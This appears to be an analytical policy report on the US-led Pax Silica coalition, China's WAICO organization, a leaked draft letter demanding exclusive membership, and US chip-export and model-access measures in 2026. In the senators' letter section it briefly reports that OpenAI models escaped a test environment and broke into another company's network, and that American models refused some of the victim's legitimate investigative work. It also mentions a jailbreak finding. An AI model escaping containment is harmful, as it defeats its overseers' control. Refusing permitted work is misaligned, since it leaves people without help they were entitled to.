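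The first infrastructure project is in the Philippines. On 16 April, the day Helberg announced that the Philippines had joined, the State Department presented plans for an industrial zone in New Clark City, north of Manila. The zone is meant to attract foreign manufacturers of chips and other electronics. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* gives its size as 16.2 square kilometers (about 4,000 acres). Bean found that the partnerships with American companies still needed to be finalized. In August the Philippine trade department said that the hub would focus on advanced manufacturing, not AI data centers, and would extend beyond New Clark City.

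At the June summit, Helberg announced plans for a similar zone in Kazakhstan, this time for minerals. Jewish Insider reported that he hoped it would be "only the first of a handful of such zones across the Pax Silica network". The Stanford program, called Foundry School, would begin with seminars taught by founders and chief executives of manufacturing companies. Stanford and the State Department would also write a curriculum for institutions in partner countries.

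Access to American technology may be worth more to members than any of these projects. In the Declaration, the signatories promise only that they "will endeavor" to provide it, which guarantees little. In the month of the summit, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no exception for citizens of Pax Silica countries, according to The National. Asked about the order, a State Department representative said that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". Helberg did not answer the newspaper's questions about Anthropic, but he said at the summit that Washington was releasing its most advanced models carefully so that friends and partners would not suffer attacks as a result.

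Some members were trying to earn access to chips by offering more supervision. In February, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, proposed a system that would let American officials continuously see where advanced chips are, who controls them and how they are used. Middle East AI News reports that G42 pitched it as a model for other Pax Silica partners. Such a system would reassure American officials far more than a signature on a declaration, whatever other organizations the partner had joined.

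How much a government would lose if Washington excluded it from Pax Silica depends partly on its agreements outside the coalition. Bean describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which each partner has separate agreements with the United States alongside the common Declaration. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has its own AI partnership with Washington. Exclusion would not cancel these agreements unless American officials chose to end them too. Taiwan takes part in summits without having signed, which is evidence that the coalition can accommodate a country it needs.

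A government excluded in late 2026 would therefore have lost mainly possible future benefits: a share in a fund that had not visibly started, priority in a shipping system still to be built, and perhaps an industrial zone. Kazakhstan had the most to lose on this list, because Washington had promised it a specific project. A government that joined for general goodwill would hardly have noticed. The threat of exclusion would become stronger if the projects succeeded. Bean argued that Pax Silica needed investment announcements and groundbreakings by its first anniversary in December 2026 to stay credible.

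### Disputes over joining

There were also reasons besides China to hesitate over Pax Silica. In May and June, some policymakers and analysts in the European Union worried that joining would reduce the bloc's freedom to set its own export controls and semiconductor policy. Supporters answered that it would make supply chains more resilient. The European Commission presented its signature as a gain for "tech sovereignty" and noted that it had adopted a package of measures for that purpose shortly before signing, including a second Chips Act to strengthen European semiconductor supply.

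The Commission has the stronger argument based on the text, since the Declaration leaves each party's policies in place. The critics were more concerned that, after the signature, American officials could cite the partnership whenever they wanted Europe to follow a new restriction. The draft letter gives this concern some support, because it shows that someone in the State Department was writing a rule about other memberships two months after the Commission signed a text without one.

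In the Netherlands, some officials and industry representatives feared that further export restrictions would hurt ASML, which sells lithography machines to Chinese customers. The government joined in June while this dispute was unresolved. It may have calculated that staying out would not have helped. In 2023, more than two years before Pax Silica existed, Washington had already persuaded the Netherlands to restrict some of ASML's sales, and ASML faces pressure because of its position in the supply chain, whatever the Dutch government signs.

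In India, by contrast, the opposition Congress party attacked the prime minister when the United States launched the coalition without India in December 2025. India joined in February. Bean lists a related criticism, that the membership is inconsistent because it excludes important countries such as Canada and Mexico. These complaints imply that membership was worth having, at least as a mark of status.

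The sharpest conflict was in the Philippines, where Pax Silica had a physical site. Joshua Bingcang heads the state agency that develops former military bases, including the land at New Clark City. On 18 May, during a visit by Helberg, Bingcang said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. He added that the Philippine government had refused and that the project would remain under Philippine jurisdiction. A week later Helberg denied that Washington had sought immunity. He wrote that his earlier remarks had been "taken out of context" and that the aim was legal certainty for investors. A State Department spokesperson declined to directly address the difference between the two accounts.

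The contradiction was never publicly resolved. Bingcang had little obvious reason to invent such a request, because it embarrassed a project his own agency was promoting. The Americans may have raised special legal arrangements for investors, and the Philippine side may have heard a demand for immunity. Either way, the Philippines rejected part of what it understood the United States to want and stayed in the coalition, which other members could take as a precedent when deciding how to answer the letter.

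Opponents outside government objected to the whole project. The farmers' organization Kilusang Magbubukid ng Pilipinas called the zone a "massive sellout" that would drive farming and fishing communities off their land. A coalition of scientists and technologists warned of "resource plunder", in which the Philippines would supply nickel, copper and cobalt while the profitable manufacturing stayed abroad. Supporters replied that the zone was a chance to move into that manufacturing. Ceferino Rodolfo, an undersecretary at the trade department, responded to the environmental objections by saying the foreign companies would have to offset the social costs of their projects without further government subsidies.

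His answer did not satisfy the critics. Protesters marched against Pax Silica again in November, when Trump came to the Philippines for a summit of Southeast Asian leaders, and the police responded with force. KAPATID, a group that supports political prisoners, counted 306 arrests in one day.

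## What China's organization asks of its members, and who has joined both

The draft letter's rule covers only initiatives that duplicate Pax Silica and whose "expectations" conflict with it. Whether WAICO fits that description depends on the agreement that 29 governments signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Chinese official accounts describe WAICO's aims at some length but give very little detail about how it will run. These accounts show some overlap with Pax Silica, but no duty that a member of both would have to break.

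### The agreement in outline

The fullest official summary comes from Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* ("The World AI Cooperation Organization will focus on three areas of work"), a report that the state news agency Xinhua published three days after the signing. They list the agreement's subjects as purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making procedures and membership, among others, but give only the headings for the last three. They don't name the organization's organs or say whether members will decide by majority, consensus or weighted votes. Their list omits funding, entry into force and withdrawal, which a treaty that creates an organization would normally cover.

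These terms would matter to a government deciding how to answer Washington. If WAICO charges dues, a member would pay every year for an organization that Washington considers a rival. If withdrawal requires a year's notice, as is common in such treaties, a government that wanted to comply with the letter could not leave quickly. And if members decide by majority, a government could be associated with a decision it had opposed.

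Sun and Zhou describe WAICO's work in more detail. The first priority is helping countries build their own AI capacity through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research, so that developing countries share equally in the benefits. The second is matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, encouraging cooperation between industries and supporting shared open-source development. The third is supporting the United Nations, including its Global Digital Compact. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states, adds the promotion of safe and ethical AI.

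This program is less demanding than the one China proposed in July 2025. Sun and Zhou no longer mention removing barriers to talent, data and technology, or aligning technical standards. They refer instead to "policy consensus" and sharing good practice. Beijing may have dropped the more demanding items to attract more signatories, or the summary may leave them out.

According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the organization "upholds the vision of extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". This phrase from the agreement is one American officials would recognize, because Beijing has used it for years to describe the Belt and Road, the program that Helberg wanted Pax Silica to block. The shared slogan is weak evidence of what WAICO will do, but it makes it easier to see why Washington regarded the organization as part of a larger Chinese project.

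Sun and Zhou write that joining does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties and will not place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development, which leaves room for limits considered necessary. This assurance is the passage most relevant to the draft letter because it is close to the opposite of the American exclusivity demand. It cannot have been a reply, since it appeared almost four weeks before the leak. Sun and Zhou attribute their information only to "relevant parties" and do not quote a clause, so it is unclear whether the treaty contains the assurance.

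### Who has signed, and who has ratified

Chinese accounts of the ceremony name only some of the 29 founders. The foreign ministry names six, including China. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and gives totals of ten African and 12 Asian countries. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) adds Ethiopia, bringing the number of named founders to 12. AsiaOne's figures add up to 28, probably because the Asian total excludes China.

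Eight more governments signed over two days at the end of July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and most of the others signed through their ambassadors in Beijing. Vietnam signed through its chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs an embassy in the ambassador's absence. WAICO therefore had at least 37 signatories when Reuters reported on the draft letter, though news stories kept using the figure of 29 for months. By 10 November the total was 38, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, but that figure fits the named later signatories only if one more government had joined.

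| Date of signing | Signatories | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia, Venezuela and 17 others | 29 |
| 30 July 2026 | Dominica | 30 |
| 31 July 2026 | Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam | 37 |
| By 10 November 2026 | One unidentified government | 38 |

EconoTimes calls all 38 "founding members", so a government apparently did not have to be in Shanghai on 16 July to count as a founder. That would have made it easier for hesitant governments to wait and see how Washington reacted.

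Under the general law of treaties, a government that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is not yet bound by the whole treaty. It must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it can end that duty by making clear that it will not become a party.

China ratified the agreement on 6 November, when the standing committee of its legislature approved it. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) reproduces the full decision, which is one sentence long and does not describe the agreement's terms. According to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), lawmakers approved it at the closing meeting of their session, along with new laws on corruption and Antarctica. China was the first signatory to ratify, nearly four months after the ceremony.

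Russia followed on 18 November. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a government resolution accepting the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government (Kazakov, 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, "Agreement on creating a World AI Cooperation Organization accepted"). This suggests that China is the depositary, the government that keeps the original treaty and records who has approved it. The resolution was Russia's second formal step, after the cabinet approved the signing of the agreement in July (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, 2026, *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*, "Cabinet approves signing of agreement on creating a world AI organization").

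Russian law requires parliament to ratify a treaty if it makes an international organization's decisions legally binding on Russia. Mishustin accepted the WAICO agreement by government resolution, so his lawyers presumably found no such power in it. This is only indirect evidence that WAICO's decisions are not legally binding, but it fits Sun and Zhou's description of a "platform" for exchange and cooperation.

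By early December, China and Russia were the only signatories known to have completed the process, and the organization had probably not begun work. The draft letter rules out "membership" in a rival initiative, and Kazakhstan could argue that it is not yet a member because it has signed but not ratified the agreement. It could satisfy the United States by leaving the agreement unratified while the question remained open, which would spare it the embarrassment of publicly withdrawing its signature. However, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev had made such a delay more awkward by proposing that WAICO hold its first meeting in Astana, since a host that had not ratified would look odd. The Kazakh newspaper Aq Zhaiyq reported the offer in *Токаев предложил провести в Астане первое заседание Всемирной организации по ИИ* ("Tokayev proposes holding the World AI Organization's first meeting in Astana").

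### Whether WAICO duplicates Pax Silica

An initiative is duplicative if it does work that another already does. The table compares the work that Sun and Zhou describe with the *Pax Silica Declaration* and the projects American officials have announced. One entry, marked in the table, comes from the AI Opportunity Statement.

| Function | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining minerals | A central aim, with a zone planned in Kazakhstan | Not mentioned |
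| Making chips | A central aim, with a manufacturing zone planned in the Philippines | Not mentioned |
| Energy and data centers | Investment and partnerships | Not mentioned |
| Protecting sensitive technology | Cooperation in enforcing each member's own policies | Not mentioned |
| Overcapacity and dumping | Protection of private investment against both | Not mentioned |
| Access to AI technology | An effort to provide it to "trusted partners" | Wider access, especially for developing countries |
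| Training | Seminars and a curriculum with Stanford University | Training and joint research, as part of the first priority |
| Business cooperation | Projects led by private companies | Matching supply with demand, and industrial cooperation |
| Open models | Support for trusted open and closed models (AI Opportunity Statement only) | Support for shared open-source development |
| Policy on AI | No common rules in the Declaration | Policy consensus and support for governance through the United Nations |

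The parts of Pax Silica that are most burdensome for members and matter most to American security have no counterpart in the published WAICO program. China does discuss subjects like those in the Pax Silica Declaration with some WAICO signatories, but outside the organization. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) reports that the two countries are deepening a bilateral dialogue on digital infrastructure, cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals. A rule about memberships would not affect this dialogue, which Brazil could continue after leaving WAICO.

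The two initiatives overlap in access, training and business cooperation. The overlap in training is harmless, since a Kazakh engineer can attend a Stanford seminar in the spring and a course in Shanghai in the fall. Business cooperation is more sensitive, because an American company may lose a contract if a ministry finds a Chinese supplier through WAICO's matching platform. But governments have more bargaining power when two suppliers compete, so they would have no reason of their own to consider the second initiative unnecessary.

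The word "duplicative" also explains little about Washington's objection, because American initiatives duplicate one another far more than WAICO duplicates them. The United States launched the Minerals Security Partnership in 2022 to bring investment into mining and refining among friendly countries. Several of its members later joined Pax Silica, which shares that aim and has others. Duplication alone would be a stronger reason to object to that partnership than to WAICO. The draft letter's argument therefore depends almost entirely on its other condition, that the two sets of expectations conflict.

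### Whether the expectations conflict

In the strict sense, two duties conflict only if a government cannot carry out both at the same time. Such a conflict is most likely over technology, because Pax Silica members want to protect sensitive technology, while WAICO promotes joint research and open-source work. Suppose a university in Kazakhstan ran a WAICO research project with a Chinese laboratory in a data center full of American chips. Washington would have good reason to object, but the rule it could enforce is the export license for those chips, which the buyer would have to follow whether or not Kazakhstan belonged to WAICO. The university could meet both commitments by running the project on other hardware.

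The two memberships could also conflict over dependence on China. Pax Silica members want to reduce "excessive dependencies", and a country that filled its ministries with Chinese AI systems through WAICO would be adding to its own. But nothing in the official summaries obliges a WAICO member to buy anything, so a government could take the training and buy its systems elsewhere.

The two sides sound alike on regulation, and each country could probably accept the other's wording. The signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement want rules that leave room for growth, and Sun and Zhou promise that WAICO will not hold back any member's AI development.

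The two sponsors do disagree about the United Nations. WAICO is meant to help carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact, which Helberg has singled out for criticism. But the General Assembly adopted the compact by consensus in 2024, and most of the governments that later joined Pax Silica accepted it then. If supporting the compact conflicted with membership in Pax Silica, most members would have the same problem.

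So the published terms do not impose conflicting duties on a country that joins both. The summary that Kazakhstan published also suggests this. A conflict could still arise from a clause that the summaries leave out, or from a later decision by WAICO's organs.

The draft letter, though, refers to "expectations", which is a looser word than "duties", and in that looser sense Washington has a case. When Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference the day after the signing, he warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. *Waico and China's AI diplomacy* (Milev, 2026) calls this a clear rebuke of American policy. Pax Silica members have signed up to building "an economic security order". A government that joins both is therefore putting its name to two opposed views of how far security should govern trade in AI. Governments often support texts that conflict, and they usually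 accept the inconsistency to keep good relations with both sides. Whether that makes a partner untrustworthy is a political judgment, which the draft letter would leave to Washington.

### China's case and its critics

China presents WAICO as a remedy for exclusion. Xi called the organization an answer to the Global South, the developing countries that have had little part in building AI or writing its rules, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and described WAICO as a "natural development" of a governance initiative Xi proposed in 2023. His presence gave Beijing support that American officials could not easily dismiss, though his remark about a handful of countries applies to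 China as much as to the United States.

The membership figures support part of China's case. Pax Silica has no African member, while at least 13 African governments, including Ethiopia's, have signed the WAICO agreement. Ethiopia's innovation ministry called membership a sign of the country's commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, and did not mention the United States. Ethiopia had no choice to make between the two coalitions, since only WAICO had admitted any African country. The draft letter's argument makes sense only for the much smaller group of governments that both sides want.

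Critics see the organization as an instrument of Chinese influence. The trade publication PYMNTS called the signing a significant step by Beijing to "institutionalize its influence" over the rules for new technologies (*29 Nations Join China-Led World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Milev, writing in Singapore's Business Times, notes that no G7 or EU country had joined and that the West is tempted to dismiss the founding as theater. He thinks that would be a mistake, because the organization can shape how countries use AI without formal authority. Habit is one plausible route, since officials who train on Chinese systems and work with Chinese open-source code will find it easier to keep using them and may write their technical rules to suit.

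The known facts support the critics' view that China leads the organization. China proposed it, hosts its headquarters, ratified first, receives at least Russia's formal notice of acceptance, and is working with the other founders to start operations. Other members can still benefit, since a training course can be useful to both Ethiopia and Beijing. How much they can restrain China will depend on the voting rules and the budget. If every member has an equal vote and dues are spread widely, a large African and Asian majority could steer the work away from Chinese priorities, but equal votes will count for less if China pays for nearly everything. Sun and Zhou mention "sovereign equality" as a principle but do not say how the decision procedures apply it.

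### How many governments have joined both

Kazakhstan is the only confirmed member of both coalitions. The same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed for it each time. Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026) ("Kazakhstan joins the AI Opportunity Partnership") confirms that he signed the AI Opportunity Statement, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirms that he signed the WAICO agreement. In late October, *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI, still described the country as a member of both.

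| | Mid-August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO signatories | At least 37 | 38 |
| Signatories known to have ratified or accepted | None | 2 (China and Russia) |
| Pax Silica members | 25 to 27, depending on the list | 25 to 27, depending on the list |
| Confirmed dual members | 1 (Kazakhstan) | 1 (Kazakhstan) |
| Confirmed WAICO signatories among the 35 | 1 (Kazakhstan) | 1 (Kazakhstan) |

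The count could be too low, because these accounts do not name 18 of the 38 WAICO signatories. Seventeen of the unnamed governments signed on 16 July. By AsiaOne's regional totals, nine of those are African, and Pax Silica has no African members. The other eight are Asian if China is indeed missing from AsiaOne's total. Japan can be ruled out because, by Milev's account, no G7 member had joined, and Singapore was still considering an invitation in September. Any unnamed dual member among the founders would then have to be India, Israel, the Philippines, Qatar, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates.

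None of those six is known to have signed. China was eager to show that its organization appealed beyond its usual supporters, so it would hardly have left an American partner such as South Korea or India off the list of names it gave to the press. It did publicize Kazakhstan, which was therefore very probably the only government in both coalitions in August.

The overlap between WAICO and the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement is less certain. Of the 20 governments known by name to have signed the WAICO agreement, only Kazakhstan is among the 26 identified signatories of the Statement. About nine of the Statement's signatories remain unidentified, and they could include another WAICO government. Such a government would receive the letter but would not be a dual member.

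Singapore is the doubtful case for December. Some online lists mark it as a member of both groupings, but in September Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, told parliament that China had invited Singapore to take part in WAICO and that the government would consider the invitation alongside its other engagements (CNA, *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives*, 2026). This means Singapore had not joined by 9 September, and any earlier listing was wrong.

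Singapore could have signed later, because the thirty-eighth signatory is unidentified and may have joined in the fall, but this is unlikely. Singapore was one of the seven founders of Pax Silica, so its entry into WAICO would have been major news for Beijing. No official source has confirmed that it joined, so Singapore does not belong in the count.

The minister also said that ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional group, had no common position on either initiative. Singapore and the Philippines already belonged to Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Laos, Brunei and Vietnam had signed the WAICO agreement. The invitation to Singapore mattered more to Washington than a single country in the count would suggest, because it meant that China was recruiting among Pax Silica's founders.

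## What the US government was doing about China and AI at the same time

The draft letter would have made membership in a Chinese-led organization a reason to keep a government out of an American one. The only other known US action between June and December 2026 that applied this test was a reported conversation in Kazakhstan. During those months, the US government kept recruiting governments with close ties to China and put new limits on chip sales to Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica. By the end of May, it had already licensed several hundred thousand AI chips for Chinese companies.

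An action supports the exclusivity demand if US officials withhold something from a government because it works with Beijing. An action undercuts the demand if officials give Chinese buyers something that a member of both coalitions would stand to lose, or if they treat loyal partners no better than anyone else. Much of what Washington did fits neither description, so the table marks it as neutral.

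| Date | Action | Office | Bearing on the exclusivity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Licenses 879,868 AI chips for Chinese companies | Commerce Department | Undercuts |
| 2 June 2026 | Sets up a voluntary government review of the most capable new models | White House | Neutral |
| 12 June | Orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models | Commerce Department | Undercuts |
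| 25–26 June | Admits new members to Pax Silica and collects signatures on the AI Opportunity Statement | State Department | Neutral |
| 30 June | Lifts the last controls on Anthropic's models | Commerce Department | Neutral |
| 6–7 July | Sends an adviser to a UN meeting on AI with all member states | White House | Neutral |
| 1 August | Invites Bangladesh to join Pax Silica | US special envoy | Neutral |
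| By 14 August | Drafts the letter | State Department | The demand itself |
| Late August | Reportedly objects, in Astana, to Kazakhstan's two memberships | State Department | Supports |
| 15 November | Signs the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners | State Department | Partly supports |
| 16 November | Requires licenses for AI chips bound for Singapore, Brazil and three other countries | Commerce Department | Supports the aim, undercuts the test |

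### Recruiting partners and selling American AI

Sergio Gor, a US special envoy, invited Bangladesh to join Pax Silica on 1 August, just over two weeks after the founding of WAICO. The invitation would have been a natural occasion to warn Bangladesh that it could join only one of the two, but there is no report that he did. A larger coalition may offer its members more, which makes exclusion a greater loss, but it also brings in governments that trade heavily with China and would resent a demand to choose.

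*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), reports that more than 12 affiliate countries also took part in the June summit alongside the members. It reports that the United States and 34 others signed the AI Opportunity Statement, which supports the view that the draft letter had at most 34 foreign addressees. It also describes the second phase of the Panama cargo project as an expansion to other Pax Silica economies, whereas Bean named Indonesia, a WAICO founder, among the countries in that phase. If the Brookings account is right, the project conflicts less with the exclusivity demand than Bean's account suggests.

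Washington was also trying to sell the American AI stack abroad, so that other countries would run their services on American chips and models. Sellers don't need exclusive customers, and they lose money when they turn buyers away. American sellers also face a strong Chinese competitor. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026. These figures come from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and are cited in The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Downloads are a rough measure, because one automated system can fetch the same model thousands of times, but a gap this wide probably reflects real popularity. A country that Washington excluded from Pax Silica could keep downloading Qwen and would have less reason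 to pay for an American model.

There is a decent argument for making countries choose early. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department staffer who now works for a congressional commission on China, warning of a "Huawei model on steroids". Huawei sold many developing countries cheap telecoms networks that were hard to replace later. Weinstein worries that Chinese AI could similarly leave countries with infrastructure that does not work with American systems. If she is right, waiting hurts Washington. However, joining WAICO does not oblige a country to buy a Chinese AI stack.

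### Chips for Chinese companies

The chip licenses are the policy hardest to reconcile with the exclusivity demand. In December 2025, the month it launched Pax Silica, the Trump administration authorized sales of Nvidia's H200, an AI chip a step behind the company's best, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department later licensed 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the records on 19 November 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The licenses allowed Tencent and its subsidiaries to buy 150,000 chips and Alibaba to buy 75,000. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the department added some of the approved buyers only after Commerce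 had approved their licenses.

The administration allowed Nvidia to sell almost 580,000 chips to China in exchange for a cut of the revenue, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026).

It is unclear how many chips reached China, if any. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips ...* (2026) reports that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China by 18 November. The licenses still matter more than the deliveries for judging US policy, because they show that Commerce was willing to let the maker of Qwen buy tens of thousands of advanced chips. Within months, State drafted a letter objecting to partners that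 joined an organization for training, joint research and policy exchange. A government in both coalitions could reasonably ask why its membership in the Shanghai organization was more dangerous than allowing those chip sales.

The licenses also weaken Reuters' interpretation that Washington hoped to starve China of resources, since advanced chips are among the things Chinese AI developers most need from abroad. But the records stop in May 2026, so they don't show whether Commerce was still approving sales when State wrote the letter.

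### New licenses for partners

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, for example by renting computing time in a Malaysian data center. Controls on exports to China do not apply to chips used this way.

On 16 November the Commerce Department moved against this practice with an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. The rule restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The five are Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

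Reports differ on when the rule takes effect. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says in 90 days, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives 19 November and attributes that date to the Commerce bureau that wrote the rule. The November date is therefore better supported, though some requirements may start later.

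The rule serves the same broad aim as the letter, because it keeps computing power from Chinese companies. But its list of countries doesn't follow coalition membership. Brazil and Indonesia helped found WAICO, Singapore helped found Pax Silica, and Malaysia and Thailand are not among the known signatories of either text. Commerce probably chose the five for their data centers, without considering their memberships.

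Singapore's place on the list is the most awkward for the State Department, because Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States one day earlier. Singapore does not seem to have provoked the restriction by joining WAICO. The Chinese organization had 38 signatories by 19 August, according to The Next Web, and EconoTimes reported the same total on 10 November. Unless a government left between those dates, none joined in the two months after Singapore told its parliament it was considering an invitation.

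Under a license requirement, Commerce can still approve most Singaporean orders. It can also attach conditions to a shipment, such as a promise not to rent the chips to Chinese customers. This makes licensing a more precise tool than the exclusivity demand for addressing the same problem.

### Access to the strongest models

When Helberg hosted the June summit, most of his guests could not use the newest American models. Five Democratic senators described the events in a letter of 3 August, which Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an undisclosed national security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The concern turned out to be what the senators call "a narrow jailbreak finding",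 meaning that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards.

The cutoff lasted 18 days. On 26 June, the second day of the summit, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a defined set of "trusted partners". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after discussions with the administration.

The senators addressed their letter to the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, and the directors for science policy and cybersecurity. They accepted that the government might have had real security reasons to act, but they objected to controls that nobody could predict. They argued that if a ministry cannot tell whether an American model will still be available next month, it will plan to do without it, and that Chinese models are cheap, widely available and easy to deploy.

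The senators asked the administration nine questions and requested answers within 30 days. Several were about procedure, such as which agencies decide, under what law, and how a company can appeal. Two were about foreign partners: how the administration would avoid disrupting access for users in allied and partner countries, and whether its actions so far could encourage others to adopt Chinese models.

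Their evidence that this was already happening is weak. They cite the share price of a Chinese lab under US trade restrictions, which roughly doubled after the suspension, but that reflects what investors expected and is little evidence of what customers did. They also cite a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. The victim had to use a Chinese model in its investigation because American models refused some of the work. Those refusals resulted from the American models' caution and may have had nothing to do with foreign-access controls.

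Some former officials still expected this shift. Saif Khan, who had advised the commerce secretary on technology, said at the panel covered by Axios that much of the world would "at least on the margin" prefer Chinese open-weight models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, a US partner, said it was "too early to tell" what the Anthropic order would mean for the spread of American technology.

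The order undercuts the exclusivity demand because it withheld one of the main benefits of partnership from both partners and rivals. Washington could instead have restored Mythos 5 first to members of Pax Silica, which would have given membership a clear value and made the threat of losing it carry weight. G7 leaders had already discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models at their mid-June summit, according to *China Proposes Global AI Cooperation Amid G7 Access Debates* (2026), a brief item from the minor outlet WireByte. The senators do not say who the "trusted partners" of 26 June were, or whether they included any foreign governments.

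The senators wrote 11 days before the leak and mention neither Pax Silica nor WAICO, but their argument applies to the draft letter. A government that gave up WAICO to stay on good terms with Washington would have been committing itself to a supplier that had shut it out without notice two months earlier.

### Contact with Beijing and public statements

There is too little evidence to draw conclusions about direct talks on AI between Washington and Beijing. Such talks would probably neither support nor undercut the letter, because a government can negotiate with a rival and still ask its partners to stay out of the rival's organizations. Both governments took part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought together all 193 member states in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The White House sent a senior science-policy adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic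 growth and liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues, who describe American participation as "at the working level". Guterres opened the Geneva meeting and went to Shanghai ten days later for the founding of WAICO, so Beijing was getting more from the UN than Washington was seeking.

Helberg has made no known on-record statement about WAICO or dual members, before or after the leak. The closest is his January answer at the Hudson Institute about countries that stay close to China.

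In June Helberg called digital sovereignty, the idea that countries should build and control their own AI infrastructure, "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios. He was criticizing governments for wanting to depend on no one, which is a different complaint from the one in the draft letter. His remark could also count as an early argument against what China was offering, since Beijing promotes a version of digital sovereignty. Its position paper for a UN meeting in July said countries should respect one another's digital sovereignty, The Next Web reported. But the European Union also pursues digital sovereignty, and it joined Pax Silica in the same week as Helberg's remark.

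Helberg, the official in charge of the coalition, had defended the approval of certain Nvidia chip exports to China at a briefing for foreign journalists around the launch of Pax Silica, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. He presented the sales as part of an effort to lead in innovation while spreading technology worldwide. He had said nothing on the record against joining WAICO.

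After the leak, Paul Kapur was the only named official linked to the draft's argument, through the second-hand account of his visit to Astana. Officials may have dropped the draft or decided to press its argument in private, and the department's public silence is equally consistent with both.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States and nine partners signed the *San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity* at Helberg's November retreat. The partners were the other six founders of Pax Silica (Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom) plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of the State Department release. These ten governments were the first to sign the original Pax Silica Declaration,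 which probably explains why Kazakhstan, the European Union and all the other later members were missing.

The declaration uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier Pax Silica texts used "artificial intelligence". The change follows the department's new wording rule and does not limit the declaration to future AI.

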